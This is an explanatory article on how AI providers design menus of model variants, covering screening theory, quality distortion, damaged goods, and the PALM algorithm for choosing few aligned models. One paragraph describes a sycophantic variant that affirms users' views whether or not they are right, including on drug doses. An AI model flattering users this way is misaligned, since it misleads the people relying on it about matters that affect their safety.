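# Menus of AI model variants: will providers degrade some options, and do users choose well?

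## What is a menu of AI variants, and why is it a screening problem?

Companies that sell access to AI models usually offer several versions. A user of a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can choose between free and paid plans, quick and slow answers, and a warm or dry manner. A variant is any version that a user can select, with its own behaviour, capability or terms, and a menu is the set of variants and prices that a provider offers to everyone. Economists have studied such menus since the late 1970s as a screening problem, in which a seller cannot observe what each buyer needs or would pay, and so designs the menu to make buyers sort themselves through their choices. For AI users, the questions are whether a provider gains by making some variants worse than they need to be, and whether users pick the variant that serves them.

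### Three variants, three kinds of user

A hypothetical provider offers three variants. Small is fast and cheap, Large is slower and more capable, and Blunt has the same abilities as Large but criticises more freely. The customers include students who want summaries of their reading, engineers who debug code, and novelists who want criticism of their manuscripts. The provider knows roughly how many customers of each type it has, but not which type a new customer is.

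Real providers do know something about their users. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, the ads on the free plan depend on the user's current question, rough location and device, so the provider can see topics. But a topic does not reveal how much a good answer is worth to the user. The same question about a lease may come from a curious student or from a landlord about to lose a lawsuit. And a provider that posts one price list for everybody makes little use of its guesses about individual users.

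### Vertical and horizontal differences

Some differences between variants are vertical, meaning all users agree which variant is better. At the same price and speed, everyone would choose the more capable model. Nearly everyone would also prefer a higher usage limit and no advertising.

Other differences are horizontal, meaning users disagree about which variant is better. The novelist wants Blunt, but the engineer may find it tiresome. ChatGPT offers a similar choice of styles. OpenAI recommends "Candid" for checking plans and drafts and "Friendly" for personal reflection, and says the choice doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. Permissiveness is often a horizontal difference too. A security researcher wants a model that will explain how an attack works, while a school wants one that declines.

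Variants are hard to sort into vertical and horizontal because each one combines several features. More reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers, improves answers to hard questions but delays answers to easy ones. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes an option for free users to give up ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. Fewer ads and more messages are each a vertical improvement, but users will disagree about whether to trade one for the other. *Screening with Product Mismatch* (Tan, 2026) treats whole line-ups of AI models as horizontal because a lightweight model fails on demanding tasks, while a powerful one is needlessly slow and costly for simple queries.

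Market data fit a mixture of vertical and horizontal differences between models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined which models businesses and developers use through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and through Microsoft's cloud service Azure. No model led in every use. Programmers relied on models close to the frontier, while considerably less capable ones dominated role-play and translation. New models in the Sonnet family, made by the AI company Anthropic, took demand mainly from older Sonnets and hardly any from other companies' models. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as vertical difference within Anthropic's line and horizontal difference between companies. The evidence is indirect because these buyers pay by use, so their choice of less capable models partly reflects price.

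Differences in alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people want from it, can be horizontal or vertical. Differences in manner are mostly horizontal, as are differences in leanings on contested questions. But a sycophantic variant, one that affirms the user's views whether or not they are right, serves everyone worse when the subject is a drug dose. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* lists, among general improvements to the model, a readiness to correct the user when simply agreeing would not help, which is how a company treats a vertical difference. Some users would still enjoy the flattery, which suggests that what people would choose can differ from what serves them.

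### Types, constraints and rent

A user's type, written θ, is what the user privately knows about their own needs and willingness to pay. In the example θ is "student", "engineer" or "novelist". The menu is a list of variants x with a price for each, open to every type:

{(x, p(x))}

Let v(θ, x) be the value of variant x to type θ, in dollars a month, and let x(θ) be the variant that the provider means type θ to choose. The incentive constraint is the requirement that each type prefers the option meant for it to every other option x′ on the menu:

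v(θ, x(θ)) − p(x(θ)) ≥ v(θ, x′) − p(x′)

The participation constraint is the requirement that each type served prefers its option to buying nothing:

v(θ, x(θ)) − p(x(θ)) ≥ 0

Ignoring the novelists, suppose there are 200 students and 100 engineers. A student values Small at $8 and Large at $12, while an engineer values them at $15 and $40. Each user costs the provider $1 a month on Small and $6 on Large. It is efficient for engineers to have Large and for students to have Small, since giving a student Large would add $4 of value for an extra $5 of cost.

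The provider would like to charge $8 for Small and $40 for Large, which would leave nobody any surplus. The engineers would spoil this. An engineer who buys Small at $8 comes out $7 ahead, and one who buys Large at $40 comes out with nothing, so they would all buy Small. To keep them on Large the provider has to cut its price to $33. The $7 is the engineer's information rent, the surplus a seller must leave a user to stop them from switching to an option meant for someone else:

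U(θ) = v(θ, x(θ)) − p(x(θ)) = 40 − 33 = 7

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) puts an AI provider in this position, but a buyer's type is now a set of values, one for accuracy on each of a continuum of tasks. With two such types, there are two possible cases. In the first, neither type wants the other's package even when the provider charges each type its full value, so the provider takes the entire surplus. In the second, one type's incentive constraint and the other type's participation constraint hold with equality, as the engineers' and the students' do above. The type that is tempted to switch still gets the efficient package, so any distortion is in the other type's package.

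The same economists argue in a later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, that each element of their theory has a counterpart in the pricing of Anthropic, OpenAI and the software platform GitHub. That makes screening a plausible description of the industry but doesn't prove it, since a provider that merely passed on its costs might also offer several plans.

### Why an open menu differs from personal prices

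The arithmetic depends on engineers being free to buy Small. In Tan's model, the seller publicly announces a price for every product, and each buyer then takes one or walks away. A provider that could recognise engineers and make them a private offer would charge them $40 for Large and refuse them Small. The engineers would lose their $7. But the provider would no longer have to worry about Small attracting engineers, so it would have an incentive to give students the best Small that is worth its cost.

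So the freedom to switch protects the engineers, but it also gives the provider a reason to make the students' variant worse. Personalised models don't create this incentive. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) studies competing providers that commit to different conversation rules for different users. If one user cannot use the rules written for another, the provider has no reason to worsen anyone's rules to deter switching.

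### Four reasons why a variant may serve a user badly

A more basic variant may be cheaper to run. Tan places products on a line from 0, the most basic, to 1, the most advanced, with costs that rise along it and an ideal point for each user. Mismatch is the distance between a user's ideal point and the variant they get. The harm to the user grows slowly at first, then steeply, as mismatch increases. Under these assumptions, even a planner with no interest in profit would give most users something more basic than their ideal. With the values in Tan's worked example, the gap is a quarter of the line.

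Savings of this kind are harmless when users know about them and pay accordingly, but users may not know. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) considers a provider that routes each prompt to a model the user cannot observe. The provider prefers the cheaper model where the user would want the stronger one.

A menu may also have too few variants to fit everyone. A novelist who wants harsh criticism of the plot but gentle criticism of the prose will find neither Large nor Blunt quite right, even though the provider hasn't degraded either one.

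Training may also have gone wrong. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) imitates this in an experiment. The researchers wrote a prompt to represent a human's values and had a language model rephrase it repeatedly, producing AI "personas" that aimed at those values but only approximated them. On every dataset, the best weighted mixture of personas matched the human substantially better than any single persona did, so every persona fell short even though they all had the same target. Because the researchers introduced the errors deliberately, the experiment illustrates this kind of failure but cannot show how common it is in commercial models.

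The last possibility is that the provider made the variant worse to steer other users. Suppose it slows Small down, which saves it nothing. A student now values Small at $7, and an engineer, who would be waiting on it all day, values it at $9. The price of Small has to fall to $7. An engineer would now gain only $2 by switching to it, so the price of Large can rise from $33 to $38. The provider gives up $200 a month on students and gains $500 on engineers. Only this case is deliberate degradation, because the provider intends the bad fit, whereas thrift, a short menu and faulty training produce it as a side effect.

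### Quality distortion and damaged goods

Quality distortion means supplying a type with less quality than would be efficient given its cost, in order to reduce information rent. A damaged good is narrower. It is a version the seller has made worse even though the better version would cost no more to supply. The slowed-down Small is both. Suppose the provider had instead shrunk the model behind Small, cutting the running cost by 50 cents and the value to a student by $1. If it did so to deter engineers, that would still be a quality distortion, because students would lose more than the provider saved, but it would not be a damaged good, because the better version would cost more to run.

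*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes two DVD players made by Sharp. The cheaper one could play European discs, but a plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button. McAfee considers only cases where the worse version is no cheaper to produce, because a competitive market would then supply only the better one. Selling the worse version at a discount must therefore be price discrimination, which means charging buyers according to what they are willing to pay. This test rarely applies cleanly to AI, because small models are cheaper to run. To detect distortion, an outsider has to weigh the loss of quality against a saving that only the provider can measure.

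Sometimes outsiders can find out anyway. In 2006 McAfee sent next-day and second-day packages by FedEx from Pasadena to four destinations at the same time. FedEx's tracking records showed that three of the second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then made the trip in one day, so slower transport did not cause the delay. Chatbot users have no comparable record of why an answer was slow or thin.

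The cause matters for blame and policy. Requiring providers to disclose which model answered would help if a provider is quietly sending prompts to a cheaper model, while better testing would help if training didn't produce the model the provider intended. A ban on deliberate degradation wouldn't fix either problem.

Such a ban also might not help where providers do degrade a variant. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, found that damaging a product may be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Whether the slowed version is an improvement depends on the alternative. It leaves each engineer $5 worse off than the original Small would. But if the provider would otherwise offer no cheap variant and sell Large for $40, the slowed version leaves each engineer $2 better off and the students no worse off, and the provider earns more.

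With 200 students, a ban would bring the original Small back, because the provider earns $4,100 a month from the original Small and Large together and only $3,400 from Large alone. With 80 students, the two variants would bring in only $3,260, so the provider would do better to drop Small and charge the engineers $40 for Large.

### What users have to know

So far every user has known exactly what each variant is worth to them, as economists usually assume. In Tan's model, buyers privately know which variants fit their needs. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how computing turns into accuracy.

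*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats the buyer as the less informed party. A data scientist choosing a model for an organisation cannot see what data or procedure the developer used in training. They have to rely on benchmarks, model cards (the developer's published description of a model) and probing the model with hostile prompts, whereas most subscribers use none of these.

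We therefore distinguish a variant's perceived value, which is what a user expects from it when choosing, from its true value, which is what it actually does for them. Suppose the engineers wrongly believe that the original Small is worth only $8 to them. None of them is then tempted by Small, so the provider can charge $40 for Large and has nothing to gain from degrading Small by slowing it down. The mistake costs each engineer $7.

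Suppose instead that the engineers judge correctly and the students cannot tell that Small has become slower or worse. The provider can then degrade Small without losing revenue from students, who still pay $8 for something now worth $7 to them, and can raise the price of Large to $39. So whether a provider gains by making a variant worse depends on which users misjudge it and whether they overrate or underrate it.

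## How many variants would it take to serve everyone well?

Every variant costs money to train, test and maintain, so even a provider that cared only about its users would offer a short menu that suits some of them imperfectly. A commercial menu can therefore be compared with the best possible menu of the same length. If it suits users about as well, there is no reason to suspect the provider of making any variant worse on purpose.

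### Users as weights on rewards

Counting the variants requires a way to describe how users differ. Developers often train models with reward functions, which score responses to prompts and are usually fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. One reward function might score helpfulness, another harmlessness and another conciseness. A user's preferences can then be described by a list of weights on these functions, w, that add up to one. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 describe someone who cares mostly about helpfulness, somewhat about harmlessness and a little about conciseness.

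Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, use this description to look for short menus that suit every possible user. They call a model's way of responding a policy, written π, so each variant on a menu is a policy. Its score for a user with weights w on d rewards is

J_w(π) = w₁r₁(π) + … + w_d r_d(π) − f(π)

Here r₁(π) is the policy's average score on the first reward, and so on, while f(π) is an optional penalty for straying from the original model. Let opt_w be the highest score that any policy could reach for that user. A menu is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, it contains at least one policy with

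J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)opt_w − δ

ε limits the percentage loss, and δ allows a further fixed loss. If ε is 0.05 and δ is zero, every user can find a variant that scores at least 95% as high as one built for them alone.

### An example with two rewards and three variants

Suppose helpfulness and conciseness pull against each other, and the best variants a provider can build have scores h and c with h² + c² = 1. A variant that ignores length scores 1 and 0, while an even compromise scores 0.71 on both. The provider offers three variants:

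| Variant | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Weight on conciseness of the users it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.97 | 0.26 | below 0.37 |
| Balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Terse | 0.26 | 0.97 | above 0.63 |

A user who weights helpfulness and conciseness equally loses nothing, because Balanced is their ideal. The worst-served users are at the edges of the ranges. Someone who cares only about helpfulness gets 0.97 from Thorough instead of 1. Someone with a weight of 0.37 on conciseness gets 0.71 from either Thorough or Balanced, but would get 0.73 from a variant made for them. Both lose about 3.4%, so the menu is an approximate portfolio with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.

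With Balanced alone, the worst-served user would lose 29%. Two well-placed variants would cut that to 7.6%, and four to 1.9%, so each doubling of the number of variants cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. Bergemann, Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in *Mechanism Design with Limited Information* (2010). When a seller offers n options to buyers with a continuous range of valuations, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

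Adding options reduces lost revenue more slowly when buyers differ in several respects. *A Quantization Procedure for Nonlinear Pricing with an Application to Electricity Markets* (2023) cites a bound on the loss of order 1/n^(2/d), where n is the number of options and d is the number of respects in which buyers differ. At that rate, cutting the loss to a quarter takes twice as many options if buyers differ in one respect, but eight times as many if they differ in three.

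### How PALM chooses the variants

Unlike the provider in the example, a real developer doesn't know in advance how a policy will score. It has to train and test the policy to find out, which is expensive. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), is designed to find a good menu while training as few policies as possible.

PALM first builds a grid of reward weights. It fixes one weight at 1 and lets each of the others be either 0 or a value from a series that rises from α to 1 by a factor of 1 + μ at each step. It repeats this for each reward, then rescales each set of weights to sum to 1. The points are closer together where a weight is small, because moving from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles a reward's importance, while moving from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it by only 10%.

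PALM then searches the grid without training a policy for every point. For each point, it tracks the best score that any existing policy achieves and an upper limit on what a new policy could achieve. The limit comes mainly from averaging. If one user's weights lie halfway between those of two others, any policy's reward for the middle user is the average of its rewards for the other two, so it can't exceed the average of the other two users' optimal scores.

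In the example, suppose the provider has trained a policy for helpfulness alone, which scores 1 for a user who wants only that, and Balanced, which scores 0.71 for a user with equal weights. For someone halfway between these two users, the ceiling is 0.85 and the better policy scores 0.75. If this shortfall of 0.10 is within the tolerance, PALM counts the point as covered. Otherwise the point stays uncovered, and PALM trains its next policy at the uncovered point with the largest shortfall.

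Finally, PALM prunes its set of policies. It keeps the policy that covers the most grid points, then the one that covers the most remaining points, and so on until every point has a good enough policy.

### A very loose guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove that the finished menu P has at most this many policies:

|P| ≤ d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

In return, ε is at most 2μ and δ is at most 3dαR_max + 2μf_max, where R_max is the largest total reward a policy can collect (ignoring signs) and f_max is the largest penalty. With μ = 0.05, α = 0.01 and no penalty, users might lose up to 10% of their best score, plus 6% of R_max with two rewards or 9% with three. The bracketed term is then about 555, so the bound is 2 × 555, or about 1,100 variants, for two rewards and 3 × 555², or more than 900,000, for three.

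No provider will offer 1,100 variants, and the example above did better with three. The bound is loose because it counts every point on the grid, as if no two neighbouring users could share a variant. Each extra reward multiplies the number of grid points by several hundred, so the bound grows quickly. It grows more slowly if each user cares about only a few of the available rewards. With that number fixed, the bound grows polynomially with the total number of rewards.

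### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested PALM on four tasks with small open models. For maths answers, they fully retrained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for each set of weights. For HelpSteer, a collection of general prompts, they trained a small add-on to the same model. For the other two tasks, they blended the predictions of 7-billion-parameter models, each already trained for one reward, during text generation. They compared PALM's menus with equally long menus built from evenly spaced or randomly drawn weights. The table shows the loss of the worst-served user in a sample of weights not used to build the menus.

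| Task and rewards | Variants | PALM | Even spacing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: brevity, helpfulness | 1 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety: helpfulness, harmlessness | 1 | 44.5% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% | 67.5% |
| | 4 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Assistant: helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 34.9% |
| | 6 | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 26.3% |
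| HelpSteer: four qualities, including coherence and safety | 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

The number of variants needed depends on how much the rewards conflict. One model serves nearly everyone on the maths task, where a short correct answer is usually also a helpful one. On the safety task, a single model serves some users badly, but adding a second removes most of the problem. In every task, six or fewer variants brought the worst loss below 7%.

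The theorem does not guarantee these good measured results, because the experiments used grids so coarse that it does not rule out a user losing their entire best score. The percentages also depend on which score counts as zero for each reward. For the safety and assistant tasks, zero is the lowest score among a reference set of policies, so a 44% loss does not mean that the answers are 44% less useful.

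PALM also had the advantage of training more variants than it kept. For HelpSteer, it trained variants at 11 or 12 of 14,911 grid points and kept five, whereas each rival menu was made by training only five. But when Kim and colleagues ran PALM's search on an evenly spaced grid, with a similar amount of training, the results were generally somewhat worse, so PALM's choice of grid does seem to help.

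### Do weights describe real people?

All those scores come from reward functions, and no human user took part. The result matters for real menus only if people's preferences resemble fixed lists of weights.

There is some evidence that adjusting a model's answers to each person's preferences serves people better. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used 15 choices from each of 28 volunteers to estimate how much weight they gave to different basic rewards, then adjusted GPT-4o's answers to match. The volunteers preferred the adjusted answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. No one compared them with answers adjusted for somebody else, so some of the gain may come from changes that everyone would have liked. In a separate test on partly synthetic data, using more than about six basic rewards brought little improvement,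 which would keep the number of variants manageable.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal differences in taste help predict people's choices. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then predicted choices that the model had not seen. On two large human preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions. On Community Alignment, removing it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the result held even for people who had made 250 or more choices. The method can detect strong personal tastes. After the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. They caution that it could still miss tastes that are weaker or take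 a different form.

*LoRe* (2025), which gives each user a set of weights over shared rewards, reported high accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues also found that its released code formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones, so a model could tell them apart by their brackets and quotation marks. When they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

So the best current evidence is against fixed personal weights, at least as these methods measure them. But one variant still might not suit everybody, because people in these collections do disagree, and even the better model predicted only about two-thirds of choices on Community Alignment. A person's weights may change with the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that they do, with accuracy far outweighing politeness on factual questions. If weights do change this way, a menu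 helps people who switch variants between tasks more than people who pick one and keep it.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of reward functions that splits over any two responses in the same proportions as the population does, with no description of individual users. A simple version of the argument shows why a small set can work. If the set consists of the preferences of k people drawn at random, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 people give a typical error of no more than ten percentage points, however many qualities people care about. This guarantee differs from PALM's, because a set can match the population's disagreements on every question and still contain no member that agrees with a particular user across all of them.

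A provider could also build a variant for each person instead of offering a menu, but that requires data from each person. In simulated robot control, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found that a few shared policies outperformed individual ones when each user had given 10 to 50 pieces of feedback. Individual policies improved steadily with more feedback and could overtake the shared ones when feedback was plentiful.

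### What the guarantee leaves out

Prices do not appear in J_w(π), so a menu can pass the test even if the variant that suits a user costs more than it is worth to them. The test also assumes that the provider has no interests of its own, but a real provider may choose the most profitable mismatch. It may also choose the number of variants for profit. In *Screening with Persuasion* (2022), a seller who also controls what buyers learn about its products earns most from a finite menu, which under some conditions has a single item.

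The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that the chosen rewards fail to score. If no reward measures frankness, the novelist who wants harsh criticism may find nothing suitable even on a menu with an ε of zero. A test by Kim and colleagues is partly reassuring. When they scored the HelpSteer menus on all 19 available qualities instead of the four used to build them, the worst loss with three variants rose only from 14.2% to 16.7%. But all 19 scores come from the same reward model, so none of them would capture what that model misses.

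The guarantee ensures that a good variant exists for each user, but not that the user will find it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a portfolio could serve as a menu of presets for people who cannot state their weights. Their example shows how hard it would be to label the presets. They asked three variants from the safety task whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The variant trained on the first reward alone answered that it depends on your perspective, and the one trained on the second alone answered that it is not wrong. A 70/30 mixture answered that people generally consider it wrong, which neither of the others had said. If the weights follow the order in which the paper lists the rewards, the variant that answered "not wrong" was trained purely for harmlessness, and a user who chose a preset labelled "most harmless" would not expect that answer. Sample answers would make better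 labels than weights, though a user would need to see more than one.

Users who choose badly can also lose the benefit of having a menu. In the example with Thorough, Balanced and Terse, users who pick at random average 0.64 whatever their weights, while Balanced alone would give all of them 0.71. People do better than random, but *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) cites earlier research in which they did not reliably pick their favourite item from a set. A user who cares only about helpfulness, and whose mistakes are split evenly between Balanced and Terse, must pick Thorough at least 46% of the time to do better with the menu than with Balanced alone.

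## Why would a seller make its cheaper option worse on purpose?

A cheap variant that suits its intended users may also attract users who would have paid for a better one. The provider can steer those users to the better variant by cutting its price or by making the cheap one worse. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Jules Dupuit, who thought that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten off passengers who could afford second class. Economists have since worked out when this practice is profitable and whom it harms.

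### Two types of user

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) sets out the standard model. A user with taste θ for quality values a version of quality q at θq. There are n_L low types, with taste θ_L, and n_H high types, with a stronger taste θ_H. Supplying one user with quality q costs C(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the last.

There are two incentive constraints and two participation constraints, but only two of the four determine the prices. The low types pay everything their version is worth to them, because otherwise the seller could raise both prices by the same amount without losing anyone. The high types are indifferent between the two versions, because otherwise the seller could raise the price of the better one. So the prices are

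p_L = θ_L q_L

p_H = θ_H q_H − (θ_H − θ_L) q_L

The last term is the high type's information rent. The other two constraints then hold automatically. High types buy rather than leave because even the cheap version is worth more to them than its price, and low types would not pay the price of the better version.

The rent depends on the quality of the cheap version and not on that of the expensive one. The most profitable qualities satisfy

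C′(q_H) = θ_H

C′(q_L) = θ_L − (n_H/n_L)(θ_H − θ_L)

where C′(q) is the cost of a little more quality. High types get the efficient quality, the level at which a further improvement would cost exactly what it is worth to them. The seller can charge them in full for any improvement, and nobody else is tempted by their version. Low types get less than the efficient quality because improving their version raises the rent of every high type.

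Suppose θ_L is 6, θ_H is 8, the cost is q²/2 and each type has the same number of users. The efficient qualities are then 6 and 8. The table shows the seller's profit, in dollars, as it lowers the quality of the cheap version and keeps the better one at 8.

| Quality of cheap version | Profit per low type | Price of better version | Profit per high type | Profit from one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
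| 6 | 18 | 52 | 20 | 38 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 54 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 56 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 58 | 26 | 39.5 |

The first cut in quality loses the seller 50 cents on each low type and gains $2 on each high type. Near the efficient level, the last bit of quality is worth little more to a low type than it costs to produce, so removing it loses the seller almost nothing. Each cut also lets the seller raise the price of the better version by the same $2. Mussa and Rosen therefore conclude that some reduction always raises profit. Each further cut loses more on the low types, and in this example the seller stops at 4.

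The seller lowers q_L further as the ratio of high types to low types rises. Once there are three high types for every low type, q_L reaches zero. The seller then stops serving the low types and charges the high types $64, the full value they place on the better version. *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) found the same pattern for a seller that offers different quantities of one good, and showed that the analysis also applies to quality.

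High types lose more than low types under the monopolist's menu, even though low types get the worse product. If competition drove prices down to cost, a high type would come out $32 ahead and a low type $18 ahead. Under the monopolist's menu, the high type comes out $8 ahead and the low type breaks even, so the high type loses $24 and the low type loses $18. Mussa and Rosen prove that the loss generally grows with a user's taste for quality, and is greatest for the users with the strongest taste, whose quality the seller doesn't reduce.

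### Virtual value

The same trade-off applies when users have many different tastes. Let F(θ) be the share of users whose taste is θ or lower, and f(θ) the density of users at θ. If the seller slightly improves the version meant for users at θ, each of them will pay θ more per unit of quality. But the improved version is also more tempting to everyone with a higher θ, so the seller has to cut the price for all of them. Dividing the net gain by the number of users who get the improvement gives

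φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Economists call this the virtual value. It is what the seller can collect by giving a user more quality, minus the extra rent it must then leave to users with stronger tastes. The amount subtracted is large when many users lie above θ and few lie at θ.

The seller improves each user's version until the marginal cost of quality, C′(q), equals the user's virtual value, φ(θ). Efficiency would require it to equal the user's taste, θ. For the user with the highest taste, φ(θ) equals θ and quality is efficient, because there are no users with a higher taste who might switch down to that version. Suppose tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The virtual value is then 2θ − 10, so the seller treats a taste of 8 as if it were 6. Below a taste of 5 the virtual value is negative, and the seller would not want to serve those users even if quality were free to produce. In Mussa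 and Rosen's version of this case, the monopolist serves half as many users as a competitive market would.

The price cuts extend to every better version because each type is only just willing to pay for its own version rather than take the next one down. Maskin and Riley show this by contradiction. If some users strictly preferred their version to the next one down, the seller could earn more by slightly raising the price of that version and every better one, without changing anyone's choice. The rule for quality may not hold where few users have intermediate tastes. The virtual value may then fall as θ rises, in which case the seller gives a whole group of users the same version.

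### When a better version costs no more

In the standard model, a worse version costs less to supply, but a damaged good saves the seller nothing. The seller's only reason to offer it is therefore its effect on prices.

Suppose an AI provider has 100 users and no running costs. The full version of its model is worth $100 a month to high types and $40 to low types. The provider can switch off some features, which neither costs nor saves anything, to make a damaged version worth $50 to high types and $35 to low types.

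Suppose 30 users are high types and 70 are low types. If the provider sells only the full version, it does best to charge $40 and serve everyone, which brings in $4,000. If it sells both versions, it can charge $35 for the damaged one. A high type who bought that would come out $15 ahead, so the full version can cost at most $85 before high types switch to the damaged one. The provider then earns 30 × 85 + 70 × 35 = $5,000. Each high type now pays $85 for the full version instead of $40, a loss of $45.

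Now suppose there are 60 high types and 40 low types. With one version, the provider would charge $100, sell only to the high types, and earn $6,000. With the menu, at the same prices as before, it would earn 60 × $85 + 40 × $35 = $6,500. Each high type would also be $15 better off, paying $85 for the full version instead of $100.

| High types out of 100 | Best single price | Revenue from one version | Revenue from the menu | Effect of the menu on each high type |
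|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 | $4,000 | $3,750 | not offered |
| 30 | $40 | $4,000 | $5,000 | loses $45 |
| 60 | $100 | $6,000 | $6,500 | gains $15 |
| 80 | $100 | $8,000 | $7,500 | not offered |

The menu is most profitable when between 10% and 70% of users are high types. Below 10%, the higher price on the full version doesn't make up for the $5 lost on each low type. Above 70%, giving every high type a $15 discount costs the provider more than it earns from the few low types. Within this range, high types lose from the menu when they make up less than 40% of users, because the provider would otherwise have sold to everyone at $40. They gain when they make up more than 40%, because the provider would otherwise have sold only to them, without the discount.

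### Which kinds of damage pay

The damage in the example removes half of the product's value for high types but only an eighth for low types. Suppose instead that the damaged version kept 80% of its value for everyone, making it worth $80 to high types and $32 to low types. A high type could gain $48 by buying it at $32, so the seller would have to lower the price of the full version to $52. With 30 high types and 70 low types, the seller would earn 30 × 52 + 70 × 32 = $3,800, which is less than the $4,000 from offering one version.

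No other percentage would work better. If the damaged version keeps a share β of its value for both types, the menu's revenue is

β × (revenue from selling to everyone at $40) + (1 − β) × (revenue from selling to high types at $100)

That is an average of what the provider could earn by selling only the full version at two different prices, so it can't exceed the better of the two. Damage that lowers the value by the same dollar amount for everyone doesn't help the provider either. If each type valued the damaged version $5 less than the full one, the provider could charge $35 for the damaged version and only $5 more for the full one, but everyone would have paid that $40 anyway.

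McAfee turned this into a general condition. Let v be what the full version is worth to a user, λ(v) what the damaged version is worth to the same user, and c the cost of supplying either one. If

(λ(v) − c)/(v − c)

stays level or rises with v, the seller should offer only the full version. If the ratio falls as v rises at the price a one-version seller would charge, adding the damaged version is profitable. With no running costs, the ratio in the first example falls from 87.5% for low types to 50% for high types. With proportional damage it is 80% for both.

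McAfee's condition depends on how much different users value the two versions. The number of users of each kind matters only through its effect on the single-version price. The numbers mattered directly in the example because it has only two types of user, with none between $40 and $100. McAfee's users have a continuous range of values, so some always fall just short of the single-version price, and the seller can start by selling the cheaper version to those few.

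Anderson and Dana (2009), in *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?*, stated the condition for a wider class of products. They define surplus as what a product is worth to the user minus what it costs the firm. Offering several versions increases profit if and only if an upgrade raises surplus by a larger percentage for users willing to pay more. In the first example, upgrading from the damaged version to the full one raises surplus by 100% for users willing to pay more and 14% for the others. With proportional damage, the increase is 25% for both.

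Because this condition counts each version's own cost, it also applies to small AI models that are cheaper to run. Suppose every user values a smaller model at 80% of what they would value the full one, and it costs $5 a month to run instead of $20. With 30 high types and 70 low types, a menu with both models earns a profit of $2,850, while the best single product, the small model at $32, earns $2,700. Moving from the small model to the full one raises surplus by 7% for high types and lowers it by 26% for low types, for whom the improvement is worth less than it costs. So a weak cheap model is much less suspicious if it saves a lot of computing. Cost savings also explain why Mussa and Rosen's seller offers several qualities even though its users value quality in fixed proportions.

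A provider that wants to damage a product profitably should therefore limit features that only high types need. McAfee describes an ideal damaged version, worth as much to low types as the full version and no more than that to high types. In the example, everyone would value it at $40. The provider could then charge $40 for it and $100 for the full version, and would earn as much as if it could recognise each user's type. A limit on document length might come close to this if only professionals had long documents, but a general loss of accuracy would probably bother both groups.

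### Who gains and who loses

The case with 60 high types illustrates Deneckere and McAfee's theorem that damage can be a Pareto improvement. The provider earns $500 more, each high type gains $15, and the low types get a product worth exactly what they pay. Hahn (2002), in *Damaged Durable Goods*, proves the result for any two-type market where the seller would otherwise serve only high types. The low types can't end up worse off, because they weren't buying before. The high types must gain, because the seller has to cut the price of the full version to keep them from switching to the damaged one. If the low types differed slightly among themselves, those who valued the damaged version at more than its price would gain too.

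According to Hahn, a seller with no running costs will want to do this only if the damaged version's value to a low type exceeds its value to a high type multiplied by the share of high types. Here the condition is met, since 35 exceeds 0.6 × 50, or 30. Hahn considers the condition stringent because the damage must hurt high types much more than low types.

The result reverses when the seller would otherwise have served everyone. With 30 high types, the provider gains $1,000 from the menu, but the high types lose $1,350 in total. The $350 difference is the value lost by damaging the product, $5 for each of the 70 low types. The low types are no worse off only because the provider was already charging them everything the product was worth to them.

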